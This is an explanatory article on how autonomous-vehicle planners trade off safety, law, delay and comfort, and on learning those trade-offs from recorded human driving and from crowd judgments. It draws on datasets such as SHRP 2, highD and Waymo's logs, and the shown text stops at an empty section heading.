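# Learning Human Values and Driving Preferences from Behavioural Data for Autonomous Vehicles

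## How a self-driving car chooses, and where human preferences enter

In a self-driving car, or autonomous vehicle, software does some or all of the driving. With each new sensor observation, the software chooses what the car will do over the next few seconds. Usually several options are safe, but they differ in how much room they leave other people, how closely they follow traffic law, how long the trip takes and how the ride feels, so choosing one means trading these off. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) wrote in *The Reasonable Crowd* that there is no consensus on how cars should strike that balance. Developers increasingly look to people for an answer by recording how they drive, asking them which of two ways of driving is better, and fitting software to the data.

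### Scoring trajectories

A self-driving car's planner chooses a trajectory, meaning a path together with its timing, usually for the next few seconds. A trajectory is more detailed than an instruction like "turn left at the church". It specifies where the car should be and how fast it should be moving at every moment up to the planning horizon, for example 40 cm left of the lane centre at 6 metres per second two seconds from now.

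*QuAD* (Biswas, Casas and colleagues, 2024) describes a fairly typical planner. It takes the lane centre lines from a detailed map and generates candidate trajectories covering the next five seconds. Some keep to the lane, while others change lane, nudge around an obstacle or brake hard. The planner computes a cost for each candidate and picks the one with the lowest cost. It repeats this process with each new observation. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) uses as a building block, considers only fifteen candidates, which combine five target speeds with three sideways positions.

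To compare candidates the planner needs numbers. A feature is a measurable property of a trajectory, such as its clearance to a cyclist or the delay it causes. A cost function turns the features into a single score, lower being better, and a reward function is the same thing with the sign flipped. The simplest version, still in wide use, is a weighted sum:

cost(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + … + wₙfₙ(τ)

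Here τ is the trajectory, each f is a feature and each w is its weight. In QuAD, the features cover the probability of a collision, the gaps to other road users, comfort, rule compliance and progress.

Human preferences enter through the weights, which engineers can set by hand or fit to human driving. Le Large and colleagues set theirs by hand, giving comfort a weight of 2, progress 5 and time to collision 7. Biswas and colleagues trained theirs so that an expert driver's trajectory would score better than the alternatives, and they required a larger margin over alternatives that lay far from the expert's path or hit something.

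### A car behind a cyclist

An invented example makes the arithmetic concrete. A car comes up behind a cyclist on a two-lane road with a solid centre line, and the opposite lane is empty. The planner has three candidates: follow the cyclist, cross the line to pass wide, or squeeze past within the lane. It measures three features:

- clearance shortfall, the number of metres by which the gap to the cyclist falls below 1.5 m
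- line crossing, which is 1 if the car crosses the solid line and 0 if it does not
- delay, in tens of seconds

The weights are 5 for clearance shortfall, 0.8 for line crossing and 1 for delay.

| Option | Clearance shortfall | Line crossing | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Cross | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Squeeze | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 |

Crossing is cheapest, so the car crosses.

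The weights act as exchange rates. One unit of delay is ten seconds, so a weight of 0.8 makes crossing the solid line as bad as eight seconds of waiting, and a weight of 5 makes every missing 10 cm of clearance as bad as five seconds. If only the line weight changes, rising to 1.5, the penalty for crossing becomes 1.5 while the penalty for following is still 1.2, so the car stays behind the cyclist. If the line weight stays at 0.8 and the clearance weight falls to 0.9, squeezing past has the lowest penalty, 0.72, and the car passes with 0.7 m between it and the cyclist. The road and the three trajectories are the same in each case. Multiplying all the weights by ten does not change the car's choice, because only their ratios affect the ranking.

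A weighted sum also lets a large enough gain on one criterion offset a loss on any other, which is its main weakness. Suppose oncoming traffic rules out crossing. Under the original weights, the car follows while the expected delay is below 40 seconds and squeezes past once it is longer. Few people would accept that. Le Large and colleagues guard against the worst trade-offs by multiplying the weighted score by separate safety scores, so a trajectory that scores zero on any of them gets zero overall. But these scores cover collisions, driving against traffic and leaving the drivable area. A pass at 0.7 m involves none of these, so the car would still be able to trade clearance for a shorter delay.

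*CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) bases a test on a real instance of this situation, in which Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta met a cyclist on a narrow road with double solid yellow lines. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025), 18 experts on automated vehicles considered a version in which the passenger is due at an important meeting and the cyclist rides at half the car's speed. The experts consistently put safety first, were more flexible about the law, and weighed efficiency and comfort case by case. Applied to the invented example, these priorities rule out squeezing past the cyclist but leave open whether to follow or cross the lines.

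Standard benchmarks don't show which weights people would endorse either. Le Large and colleagues halved and doubled their weights on progress and time to collision, and the average score over 1,118 recorded scenarios stayed between 93.85 and 94.18 out of 100. This is reassuring for engineers because the planner's results don't depend on careful tuning, but it is nearly useless for learning people's preferences. Doubling the line weight reverses the decision behind the cyclist, and an average score can hide many such reversals.

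### Where the trade-off is stored

The planner, with its cost function, is traditionally part of a modular system. Perception finds the road and the road users, prediction forecasts where those users will go, planning picks a trajectory, and control turns it into steering and braking. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, credit this design with clear objectives for each module and failures that are relatively easy to interpret. But they also note that engineers may tune perception to measures that have little to do with planning, and that information in the sensor data gets lost as it passes through the modules.

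An end-to-end system instead learns the whole mapping from sensor data to a trajectory or the controls, with driving as the final objective. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attributes the popularity of these systems to the promise of optimising all stages jointly, with fewer hand-built interfaces.

It is harder to find out why a car did something when it is driven by a plain end-to-end network. In a modular system, an engineer who wonders why the car crossed the line can print the costs behind that decision. A plain end-to-end network has no separate cost for crossing the line. Its trade-offs are spread across its internal parameters, and no single parameter sets the penalty for any one action. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) attributes the difficulty to the absence of intermediate outputs. *CARE-Drive*,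 by Suryana and colleagues, points out that existing methods for selecting the trajectory that best fits a set of stated human reasons need access to intermediate decision representations, which end-to-end foundation models do not expose.

The two designs overlap. Guan and colleagues point out that many end-to-end systems contain maps, object lists and other internal structure. But Biswas and colleagues note that some networks produce such outputs only as a side task during training and then plan without them, so the outputs don't explain the plan. QuAD is a compromise in which a learned network estimates the probability that something will occupy a given place at a given time, and a readable weighted sum determines the final choice. An engineer can see how much weight the sum gives to a buffer, but not why the network predicted an obstacle in a particular place.

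### Behaviour, preference and value

"Learning from people" can mean learning at least three things that can easily differ: their behaviour, their preferences and their values. Behaviour is what drivers do. A preference is a ranking of possible ways of driving, which people show by choosing or state in a judgment. A value is a consideration that people believe should guide driving, whether or not they follow it themselves. The same person might squeeze past a cyclist when late for work, prefer a car that waits when they are a passenger, and believe that a cyclist's safety matters more than anyone being on time. Software fitted to that person's steering will give less weight to clearance than software fitted to their judgments.

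Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018) compared how people drive with how they want an autonomous car to drive in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Fifteen people drove in a simulator. In a later session, they rode in simulated autonomous cars with four driving styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and, without knowing it, their own. They preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, but believed they were choosing their own. The style they preferred correlated strongly with the one they thought was theirs (r = 0.86), which correlated only weakly with how they had actually driven (r = 0.40).

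That study tested a small group of students in a simulator that did not move, and the pattern varied with the task. Later work has not settled whether people want a car to drive as they do. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which drivers wanted assistance systems to drive as they do and two in which all drivers wanted something more defensive. It seems unsafe to assume that a recording of someone's driving shows how that person wants to be driven.

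The step from preferences to values is more philosophical. Economists use the term "revealed preferences" for those that a person's behaviour shows. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) objects that it is unclear why such preferences should have authority over what artificial agents ought to do. They are also reliable only for choices people face in real life, so a driver who has never been stuck behind a cyclist has revealed no preference about that situation. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises AI developers for substituting preferences for values and for treating those preferences as uniform and fixed.

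*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) takes a more moderate position, which is probably more useful for driving. People construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are informative about values and can stand in for them, but they are not the target of alignment. One expert whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed in 2025, for example, argued that automated cars should follow the rules at roundabouts even where human drivers routinely ignore them, but wanted the cars to depart from the posted speed limit when keeping to it would add risk. A concern for safety explains both positions, which could not be derived from counting what drivers do.

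### Imitation and how to test it

The most direct way to use human driving is imitation learning, which skips the cost function. It trains a policy to reproduce recorded driving. A policy is the rule or network that maps what the car observes to what it does. The training data consists of many observations, each paired with the expert's response, and training adjusts the policy to minimise the average difference between its responses and the expert's.

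A common measure of the difference between planned and recorded driving is displacement error, the distance between the planned positions and the recorded ones. It does not distinguish a pass half a metre closer to the cyclist than the recorded one from a pass half a metre wider. Yang and colleagues make the same criticism about comfort, since of two trajectories equally far from the expert's, one may be smooth and the other full of needless braking.

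The better-known problem is that errors compound. Once a policy drifts slightly off the path a human would have driven, it is in a situation that is rare in the recordings, so its next error tends to be larger. *LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this on turns at junctions. One model's plans strayed outside a one-metre corridor around the human path in 2–3% of frames when it was placed at positions the human driver had passed through, and in 12% when it drove on from its own positions. Small heading errors were a major cause. Turning the car by 4° at the junction entry made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they otherwise passed, whereas shifting it sideways by 5 cm had almost no effect.

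One remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The policy drives, a teacher supplies the right response to the situations that result, and training continues on those examples. In Gao and colleagues' work on a lane-keeping model, ordinary training on recorded drives raised the pass rate on turns from 19% to 51%, and DAgger then raised it to 76%.

Compounding also explains why the type of test matters so much. In an open-loop test, the policy proposes a plan for a recorded moment and the evaluator scores it, but the plan does not affect what happens next. In a closed-loop test, on a road or in a simulator, each action affects the situation the car faces next. NAVSIM, the most widely used benchmark for end-to-end models, scores short plans and is essentially open-loop. On turns in NAVSIM, four leading models produced successful plans 86–95% of the time by a strict standard. Gao and colleagues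 found that the same models passed between 9% and 68% of turns in closed-loop simulators by a more lenient standard.

Open-loop scores can help predict closed-loop driving performance. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares eight methods and reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between the overall NAVSIM score and a closed-loop driving score, although some methods rank differently on the two. Plain displacement error is a worse predictor. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), two release checks based on it approved seven of twelve updates to a learned planner. All seven scored below the starting version in closed loop, though only three by a detectable amount.

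Closed-loop scores also need careful reading, because they contain their own trade-offs. Among the eight methods, those that drove slowly to stay safe ranked high on NAVSIM but lost points in closed loop to time limits and penalties for slow driving. People chose those penalties, and a planner that waits behind the cyclist may lose points for doing what its passengers would want.

### Three tasks for developers

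A developer who wants a car to drive by human preferences therefore has to gather evidence of them. Recordings show behaviour and judgments show preferences, but values have to be inferred from both or argued for separately. The developer then has to turn this evidence into control that works reliably in closed loop. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function that would best explain recorded driving, while other methods train the policy on people's judgments. Someone also has to be able to check what the car will trade for eight seconds of delay before it makes that trade on the road. This is possible with a readable cost function or a rulebook, which is a set of measurable driving rules with an explicit order of priority.

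## What recordings of human driving must contain

Learning trade-offs from recorded driving requires reconstructing the driver's decisions, including which options were available. Suppose a recording shows the car in the invented example staying behind the cyclist and being delayed by twelve seconds. With the weight on delay fixed at 1, following has a penalty of 1.2. If the opposite lane was empty, the driver could have crossed the solid line and didn't, which implies a line weight of at least 1.2. If a van was coming, the driver couldn't cross, so the decision implies nothing about the line weight. It implies only that the clearance weight is at least 1.5, because with a lower weight, squeezing past would have had a smaller penalty than following.

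A driver may stay in lane because the line is solid or because a van is approaching in the other lane. The car's trajectory is the same in both cases, so a developer whose data omits the van will overestimate how much the driver respects solid lines, however precisely the data records the car's own movement. A dataset must therefore record everything the driver could see, including lane markings, signals and distant traffic, in enough detail to work out which options were open at that moment.

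Even with the van in view, one decision gives only an upper or lower bound on the line weight. If the same driver waits when the delay would be six seconds and crosses when it would be twelve, the weight lies between 0.6 and 1.2. Narrowing the range this way takes many trips by one driver, and checking whether the result is typical takes many drivers in comparable situations. Averaging over those drivers can mislead, because the average weight fits none of them if half always wait and half always cross.

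Recordings must also start early enough to show, for example, whether a driver behind a cyclist has been waiting for five seconds or fifty. They must include near-misses, because ordinary driving rarely shows which margins are too small. They must come from more than one city, because data from a single city cannot separate what drivers want from what its roads and local customs make them do. None of the main public datasets meets all of these requirements.

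### Where the recordings come from

Cameras above or beside a road record every vehicle that passes, so they are the best source of data on many drivers in one place. *DRIFT open dataset* (2025) reviews the datasets filmed by drone. One of the earliest is highD, recorded on German motorways. Later ones cover cities. The pNEUMA dataset has about 500,000 trajectories, and Songdo, named after a business district in South Korea, has about a million from 20 junctions.

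A fixed view captures each driver only briefly. At 108 km/h, a car crosses the 420 m of road in highD in 14 seconds. *I-24 MOTION* (Gloudemans, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes 276 cameras on poles along 4.2 miles of motorway near Nashville, enough to watch a car for several minutes. But the tracking software loses vehicles and records them again as new ones, and *Virtual trajectories for I-24 MOTION* (2023) concludes that the data does not suit studies of long-term following. *The Swarm Intelligence Freeway-Urban Trajectories (SWIFTraj) Dataset* (2026) ranks I-24 MOTION as the largest open trajectory dataset but gives the broken trajectories as its main limitation. It also describes problems with NGSIM, an American dataset about two decades old, in which critics found unrealistically large accelerations and cars that appeared to collide. A preference model trained on such data would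 partly fit measurement errors.

Video from outside the car also doesn't show who is driving or where they are looking. Instrumented private cars can record both. The largest study of this kind, the Second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), fitted sensors to volunteers' cars in six US states between 2010 and 2013. *Summarizing Normative Driving Behavior From Large-Scale NDS Datasets for Vehicle System Development* (Beale and Ali, 2025) lists speed, pedal positions, acceleration, lane position, radar distances to objects ahead and four video views in the data. According to the US Transportation Research Board's *What is the SHRP 2 Safety Data?*, the video covered the driver's face and hands as well as the road. Drivers averaged roughly 1,600 trips and 10,000 miles each, which is enough to observe one person in the same situation repeatedly.

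The faces also make the data hard to get. Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *SynSHRP2*, explain that researchers need certification and approval from an ethics board, and then get only temporary access. Their public alternative replaces identifiable parts of the images with generated ones. It offers five still frames per event, with sensor readings from shortly before to shortly after, and covers only crashes and near-crashes. Beale and Ali have published summaries of ordinary driving, but these give the miles driven in each band of speed or following distance, without timestamps, so nobody can recover individual decisions from them.

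Robotaxis and developers' test cars have sensors covering all directions, so their logs describe the surroundings in far more detail than SHRP 2's forward radar, and perhaps in more detail than a human driver would have noticed. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has released several sets of logs. The most used for studying behaviour is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains maps and the tracked positions of road users, cut into 20-second clips. The clips can still lack important information, such as whether the light was red when a car stopped. *Can the Waymo Open Motion Dataset Support Realistic Behavioral Modeling?* (2025), by Zhang, Chung and colleagues, cites a finding that 71.7% of the dataset's traffic-signal states are unknown or absent in the raw data.

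Customers' cars could be the richest source, but carmakers keep the recordings private, so outsiders cannot check how large or representative the collections are. Footage that drivers upload is a rough public substitute. For *CROWD*, Alam, Bazilinska and Bazilinskyy (2026) selected dashcam videos from YouTube covering 10,538 towns and cities. People tend to share dramatic clips, so the team excluded crashes and other incident footage. This makes the collection more typical of daily driving but removes many near-misses. The release contains no speed or steering signals from the car, and its object labels are machine-generated and unchecked. Coverage averages only 3.4 hours per place.

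| Dataset | Size | Continuous view of one driver | Access | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD: drone video, Germany | 16.5 hours, over 110,000 trajectories | Seconds | Open | *DRIFT open dataset* |
| I-24 MOTION: roadside video, US | About 230 million vehicle miles a year pass the cameras; first release at least 40 hours | Fragments | Open | Gloudemans and colleagues |
| SHRP 2: private cars, US | 34.4 million miles, over 3,400 drivers | Whole trips, mostly over one to two years | Restricted | Beale and Ali; TRB |
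| UDRIVE: private cars, trucks and two-wheelers, six European countries | Over 88,000 hours | Long recordings over 19 months | Not verified | Alam and colleagues |
| Waymo Open Motion Dataset: robotaxi logs, US | 103,354 clips, about 570 hours | 20 seconds | Public | Zhang and colleagues |
| NVIDIA PhysicalAI-AV: sensor-equipped cars, 25 countries | 1,727 hours | 20 seconds | Under licence | Alam and colleagues |
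| CROWD: dashcams, 238 countries and territories | 36,204 hours | About 20 minutes on average | Public list of videos | Alam and colleagues |

The datasets that follow each driver for the longest time come from few countries or are hard to obtain, and those with the best view of the surroundings are cut into clips. A developer can combine datasets, but if information about a particular decision is missing from one, the others cannot supply it.

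### How much drivers vary in one situation

Comparable situations are hard to find in a dataset. Many search methods look for similar manoeuvres, such as lane changes. Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2022), in *Uncovering variability in human driving behavior*, point out that this selects situations by how the driver responded. For example, a search for drivers overtaking a cyclist leaves out those who waited behind.

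Their method compares only what the driver was responding to. It turns each scene into a set of points, one for every surrounding vehicle, with that vehicle's position relative to the driver's car and its velocity. The difference between two scenes A and B is the Hausdorff distance between the sets:

h(A, B) = the largest value, over all points a in A, of the distance from a to its nearest point in B

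H(A, B) = the larger of h(A, B) and h(B, A)

Two scenes are close only if every vehicle in each has a near counterpart in the other. If the cyclist is 20 m ahead in one version of the cyclist scene and 23 m ahead in another, and nothing else differs, the distance between the scenes is 3. Adding an oncoming van 150 m ahead to only the first version raises the distance to well over 100, because the van's nearest counterpart in the second version is the cyclist. The measure therefore correctly treats a scene with an occupied opposite lane as different from one where that lane is empty.

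Siebinga and colleagues applied this to highD. They hand-picked a moment when a driver in the right-hand lane of a motorway was following another vehicle and had room to pull out. Because a few metres sideways can mean a different lane, they weighted sideways differences ten times as heavily as differences along the road. They then compared the scene with 12.5 million others, each a single vehicle in a single video frame, and kept the 250 closest, with no vehicle appearing twice. Within three seconds, 26 drivers (10%) had changed lanes, 62 (25%) had slowed by more than 1%, and the other 162 (65%) had done neither. A figure caption in the paper gives 19 lane changes instead of 26, but this barely affects the overall result.

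Some of this variation probably comes from differences between the scenes. Surrounding vehicles were up to about 25 m from their positions in the original scene, and the comparison left out the driver's own speed, which the team regarded as part of the response. A driver closing in fast and one who had already matched the speed of the vehicle ahead could therefore count as in the same situation. Nobody asked drivers whether the scenes felt alike, and the published results cover only one scene. But the selection does not depend much on the exact tenfold weighting, since raising or lowering it by 10% changed only 5–6% of the selected vehicles.

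More fundamentally, highD shows each driver only once. The split could come from 250 people with fixed habits, or from people who would each choose differently on another day. In the first case a developer needs several sets of weights, and in the second a single set plus some randomness. Distinguishing these cases requires repeated observations of the same people, which SHRP 2 provides but drone video does not. Siebinga (2024), in *Communication-Enabled Interactions in Highway Traffic*, adds that drivers vary both in which manoeuvre they choose and in how they carry it out, and argues that researchers should assess a driver model on each separately. For example, a model could reproduce every braking curve but still mispredict how often people brake.

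Differences between groups are easier to establish. In Beale and Ali's summaries of SHRP 2, drivers aged 16 to 19 on 65-mph roads drove less than 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead for about 48% of the miles in the headway data, compared with about 30% for drivers aged 65 to 69. A cost function fitted to the younger group would penalize close following less, so the weights depend partly on the mix of volunteers.

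The same summaries show how far driving behaviour can depart from the law. The teenagers drove about two-thirds of their miles on 65-mph roads at 2.5 to 15 mph above the limit. The young women drove in the upper half of that range slightly more often than the young men. A policy that imitated these teenagers would speed most of the time, and collecting more of the same data would only make that more certain.

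### The arithmetic of rare events

Most driving involves no difficult decisions, so Waymo searched its logs for rare and demanding situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the resulting 4,021 clips, some of which have human ratings of alternative trajectories. The search covered eleven categories, including construction zones, debris and vehicles cutting in, and combined hand-written rules with a multimodal language model.

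In a trial on 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search returned 6,888 miles, or 0.11%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, roughly 2,070 miles, or 0.03% of the total.

This is the combined share for every category, so any particular kind of event is rarer. Consider one that happens once in 100,000 miles, and a developer who wants 1,000 examples of it:

1,000 examples × 100,000 miles per example = 100 million miles

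That figure is an average, and if the events occur independently, the developer needs about 105 million miles for a 95% chance of collecting 1,000 examples. If the search finds only half of the events, the developer needs twice as many miles. Dividing 1,000 examples by day or night, by whether the opposite lane is empty or occupied, and by which of three cities they come from leaves only about 83 per group.

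By this calculation, the 6.4 million miles in Waymo's trial would contain about 64 examples, and all of SHRP 2 would contain about 344. Shi and colleagues put the cost of SHRP 2 at around $155 million, or $4.50 a mile, so 100 million miles at the same rate would cost $450 million. The cameras on I-24 record that many miles of traffic in a little over five months, but they cannot record events that don't happen on a motorway, such as a driver deciding how to pass a cyclist.

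Near-misses are somewhat more common than crashes, but counts differ. TRB gives 2,705 near-crashes and 1,541 crashes for SHRP 2, while Shi and colleagues' dataset, which draws on the same study, has 6,924 near-crashes and 1,874 crashes. That is a near-crash about every 13,000 miles by the first count and about every 5,000 by the second. A developer comparing near-miss rates between datasets would first have to check that the annotators had counted the same things.

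Mining can also distort what a model learns about everyday trade-offs. Waymo's rules for cyclists select riders losing control and groups of riders, and another category covers overtaking in a narrow single lane, but a driver who simply waits behind one cyclist matches none of the published criteria. The search would probably discard that wait as routine, although it is evidence of how much weight the driver gives to delay. If the final dataset contains many overtakes and few waits, a model trained on it may learn that people hardly ever wait. Selecting by scene, as Siebinga and colleagues do, avoids this if the developer searches the full logs.

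### Checking Waymo's data from a helicopter

Many researchers use Waymo's open data to study how vehicles follow each other and change lanes. Zhang and colleagues collected independent data to test whether it suits this purpose. On clear days in late January 2023, a helicopter at 500 feet followed driverless taxis through Phoenix and neighbouring Chandler, Arizona, and filmed them and the traffic around them with an 8K camera. Software converted the video into trajectories.

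To measure the error in its own data, the team marked 40 points along a 2.2 km stretch of road, used the video to find when vehicles passed them, and compared 60 of the resulting distances with those from the software. The errors had a standard deviation of 1.1 m in distance along the road and 0.06 m/s in speed. No comparable error estimate is available for Waymo's trajectories.

The team then compared three behaviours. One was headway, the time between one vehicle and the next, as vehicles left a queue at a green light. In Phoenix, robotaxis following a human driver set off about 2 seconds behind, less than the shortest such headway in the Waymo dataset, but there were only seven of these cases, against 169 in Waymo's data. When human drivers followed other human drivers, headways did not differ significantly between the two sources (p = 0.125, with 110 cases in Phoenix and 1,788 in Waymo's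 data).

A second check compared the human drivers in Waymo's data with those in an earlier study, which had used traffic cameras to measure queues at three American junctions. Headways in Waymo's data were longer at every queue position the team compared. The second vehicle's headway averaged 2.89 seconds instead of 2.31, and the sixth's averaged 2.21 instead of 1.86. The earlier study dates from 2005 and covers other places, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

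The other two behaviours were braking to a stop behind another vehicle (38 cases from Phoenix and 775 from Waymo's data) and changing lanes between two other vehicles (13 from Phoenix and 200 from Waymo's data). For both, the team described each case by gaps and speeds over time and used dynamic time warping, which stretches two sequences to align them before measuring the distance between them. To correct for errors in the Phoenix data, the team added artificial error, observed how the distances changed, and extrapolated back to zero error.

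Phoenix cases differed from Waymo cases more than Waymo cases differed from each other, which suggests that Phoenix driving is not just another sample of what the Waymo dataset contains. On a standardised scale, the excess was 0.22 for stops and 0.18 for lane changes. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the labels 5,000 times, no shuffle produced as large an excess for stops (p < 0.0001), and few did for lane changes (p = 0.0086). These p-values probably overstate the certainty, because the shuffling was done on distances between pairs of cases, and all 29,450 cross-dataset distances for stops involve the same 38 Phoenix cases. For lane changes, Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the size of the difference than on the p-value.

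The Waymo dataset reportedly contains too few short headways and too little abrupt braking. One plausible reason is that Waymo's software estimates an object's position at each moment from later sensor readings as well as earlier ones. This smooths the tracks but can flatten sudden movements. A developer fitting a cost function to such tracks would overestimate how much drivers dislike short gaps and hard braking.

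But the authors say their design cannot show that processing caused the mismatch. Waymo's clips come from several cities and reflect software from before 2021, while the Phoenix data comes from one area in 2023, after substantial software updates. Road layout, traffic and camera type also differ. The study does show that recent Phoenix driving falls partly outside what the dataset covers.

### Machine driving in the data

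The vehicles at the centre of the Phoenix study had no human driver. The study's results on braking and lane changes may therefore reflect differences between two generations of Waymo's software, so they are weak evidence about how well the dataset represents human drivers. The only direct evidence about human drivers comes from the queues, where the two checks disagreed.

The same problem affects anyone who uses robotaxi logs as demonstrations. In *PAVE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) classified well-known datasets by who was driving. KITTI, a small German dataset from 2012, contains only human driving. The Waymo collections they examined, nuScenes from Boston and Singapore, and Zenseact's European dataset all mix human and automated driving without labelling which is which. Xu and colleagues confirm that WOD-E2E also contains both. A policy trained to imitate the recorded car in these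 mixed datasets will partly learn from an older planner, including any trade-offs its engineers set by hand. For example, if the older planner waited behind cyclists because it was heavily penalised for crossing lane lines, the new policy may also wait, and this could be mistaken for patience learned from human drivers.

Li and colleagues' own dataset labels every frame. It contains 140 hours from production cars by Tesla, NIO, XPeng and others in seven cities in China and the US, but most of it is automated driving, which it was built to study. For human behaviour, a developer can instead use the other vehicles in a robotaxi's log, most of which have human drivers. But the log records the scene from the robotaxi's position, so it may not include what those drivers could see, and it rarely shows where they were going.

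### What more data buys

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), a Waymo study of how much driving models gain from more data and computing power, avoided the mixture. It used only demonstrations by safety drivers, the people who sit behind the wheel of the company's test cars. The dataset covers 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles, nearly 800 times as many hours as the public motion dataset. However, safety drivers are trained employees, and ordinary drivers may behave differently.

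The team trained 84 models, with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, to predict the next 11 seconds of movement for eight road users from the previous five seconds. It wanted to know how the prediction error, or loss, falls as the computing power used in training grows. The results fitted this curve:

L(C) = aCᵇ + L∞

C is the amount of computation, b is negative, and L∞ is a floor that further computation does not lower. The first term is a power law, in which each tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the error above L∞. The best use of ten times the computation was to make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best models were also about 50 times smaller than language models trained with the same computation. Smaller models suit cars, which have to run them with little delay, but driving models therefore need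 a lot of data for their size.

Better prediction also led to better driving in closed-loop simulation. Each test lasted 30 seconds and counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. Failures fell steadily as computation grew. Earlier studies often found that open-loop scores are poor predictors of closed-loop driving, but Baniodeh and colleagues point out that those studies compared different kinds of models, while theirs varied only the scale. They add that their range of computation is too narrow to establish a power law for driving performance.

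Recordings of other road users can be a cheaper source of training data than demonstrations. Models trained only on the other road users in Waymo's logs could still predict the test car's movements. Ten miles of observed driving were as useful as two to three miles of demonstrations. Waymo's own vehicles recorded all the observations on the same trips as the demonstrations, so footage from elsewhere may be less useful.

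The floor is harder to interpret. It may reflect the limits of this dataset, in which many examples overlap and the models received only a basic description of each scene, or it may reflect real unpredictability in human driving. If 10% of drivers pull out and 65% carry on in what looks like the same situation, no model given only that situation can predict every choice. More miles would improve the estimate of those percentages, but predicting one driver's choice would require information about that driver. Some miles also help more than others. Baniodeh and colleagues note that uneventful driving, such as going straight, dominates their data, and they cite a study of 30,000 hours in which a larger share of rare scenarios brought significant gains.

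Scale did not settle how assertive the car should be either. In the closed-loop tests, each model generated 128 possible trajectories and chose one that lay close to the others, with a bonus for progress. The team tuned this bonus separately for each model so that the ratio of getting ahead of the human driver to falling behind was about the same for all of them. The bonus is an explicit weight on progress, similar to the weight on delay in the cyclist example, and engineers still had to set it. The test also used the safety driver's progress as the standard, so a car that waited behind a cyclist whom the safety driver had passed could fail for being slow, even if its passenger and the cyclist both preferred the wait.

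## Asking people to judge driving

A recording shows only the option the driver took. If the car in the invented example followed the cyclist, the developer has to infer how the driver would have ranked crossing the line and squeezing past. Asking people is more direct, because a researcher can show someone several ways of driving through the same scene and ask which is best. These can include ways that are too rare to appear in logs or too dangerous to try. Helou and colleagues make this argument for simulated scenes, since human demonstrations are more realistic but hard to obtain for such situations.

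People can also disapprove of common driving habits, including their own. The teenagers in SHRP 2, who usually broke the speed limit on 65-mph roads, might still say that a car keeping to the limit drives better. Their answers would depend partly on what a researcher showed them and how the researcher worded the question.

### Comparing two drives

Helou and colleagues, most of whom worked at the self-driving company Motional, built the Reasonable Crowd dataset by asking people to compare pairs of simulated drives. They made 92 traffic scenarios and produced 576 drives through them. Most of the drives are flawed, because the team wanted difficult trade-offs. The average drive broke four of the team's 14 driving rules, and only about 4% broke none. Around 14% of the pairs people compared included a collision.

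The team recruited annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Annotators watched two videos of a car travelling through the same scenario and picked the one with the "more reasonable" driving. To qualify, they needed more than 3,000 approved tasks, an approval rate of at least 97% and over 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, and they had to pass a test of easy video pairs. Sixty-five people compared 1,682 pairs and gave 40,560 answers, or about 24 per pair.

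The team measured agreement on each pair as

a = |n₁ − n₂| / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of annotators who preferred the first and the second drive. An even split gives 0 and a unanimous vote gives 1. In one pair, the car hit another vehicle in the first video and a pedestrian in the second. Of 34 annotators, 29 preferred the first, so a = 24/34, or 0.71.

| Agreement (a) | Size of the majority | Pairs | Share of pairs |
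|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 50–60% | 180 | 11% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 60–70% | 146 | 9% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 70–80% | 325 | 19% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 80–90% | 268 | 16% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 90–100% | 763 | 45% |

Annotators were nearly unanimous on just under half of the pairs and split almost evenly on about one in nine. These shares don't measure how often people disagree about real driving, because the team chose pairs of varying difficulty.

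To get a single answer for each pair, the team combined all the comparisons into a score for each drive and labelled the higher-scoring drive as the more reasonable one. Among annotators who had judged at least ten pairs, the median agreement with these labels was 84.1%, which is a useful yardstick for any model fitted to them. The labels don't show the size of the majority, so one pair involving pedestrians on a crossing, over which annotators split 13 to 7, is labelled the same way as a pair with a unanimous vote.

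Some of the disagreement is probably noise. The videos did not always show clearly whether a collision had happened, which might explain some of the five votes for hitting the pedestrian. Each annotator also had to decide how much safety, law and courtesy should count in judging what was "reasonable". That suits a study of trade-offs, but the annotators gave no reasons for their answers, and Helou and colleagues recommend that future annotators comment on each choice.

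In a result relevant to the cyclist example, all 14 annotators who saw a particular pair preferred the car that strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road to the one that passed much too close to a vehicle on its right. Assuming the same for cyclists would be risky, because the dataset contains no bicycles. It also has no traffic lights or stop signs, and the weather is always sunny. Other road users follow fixed paths whatever the car does, so a car that cuts in never makes anyone brake.

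### Expert ratings of difficult moments

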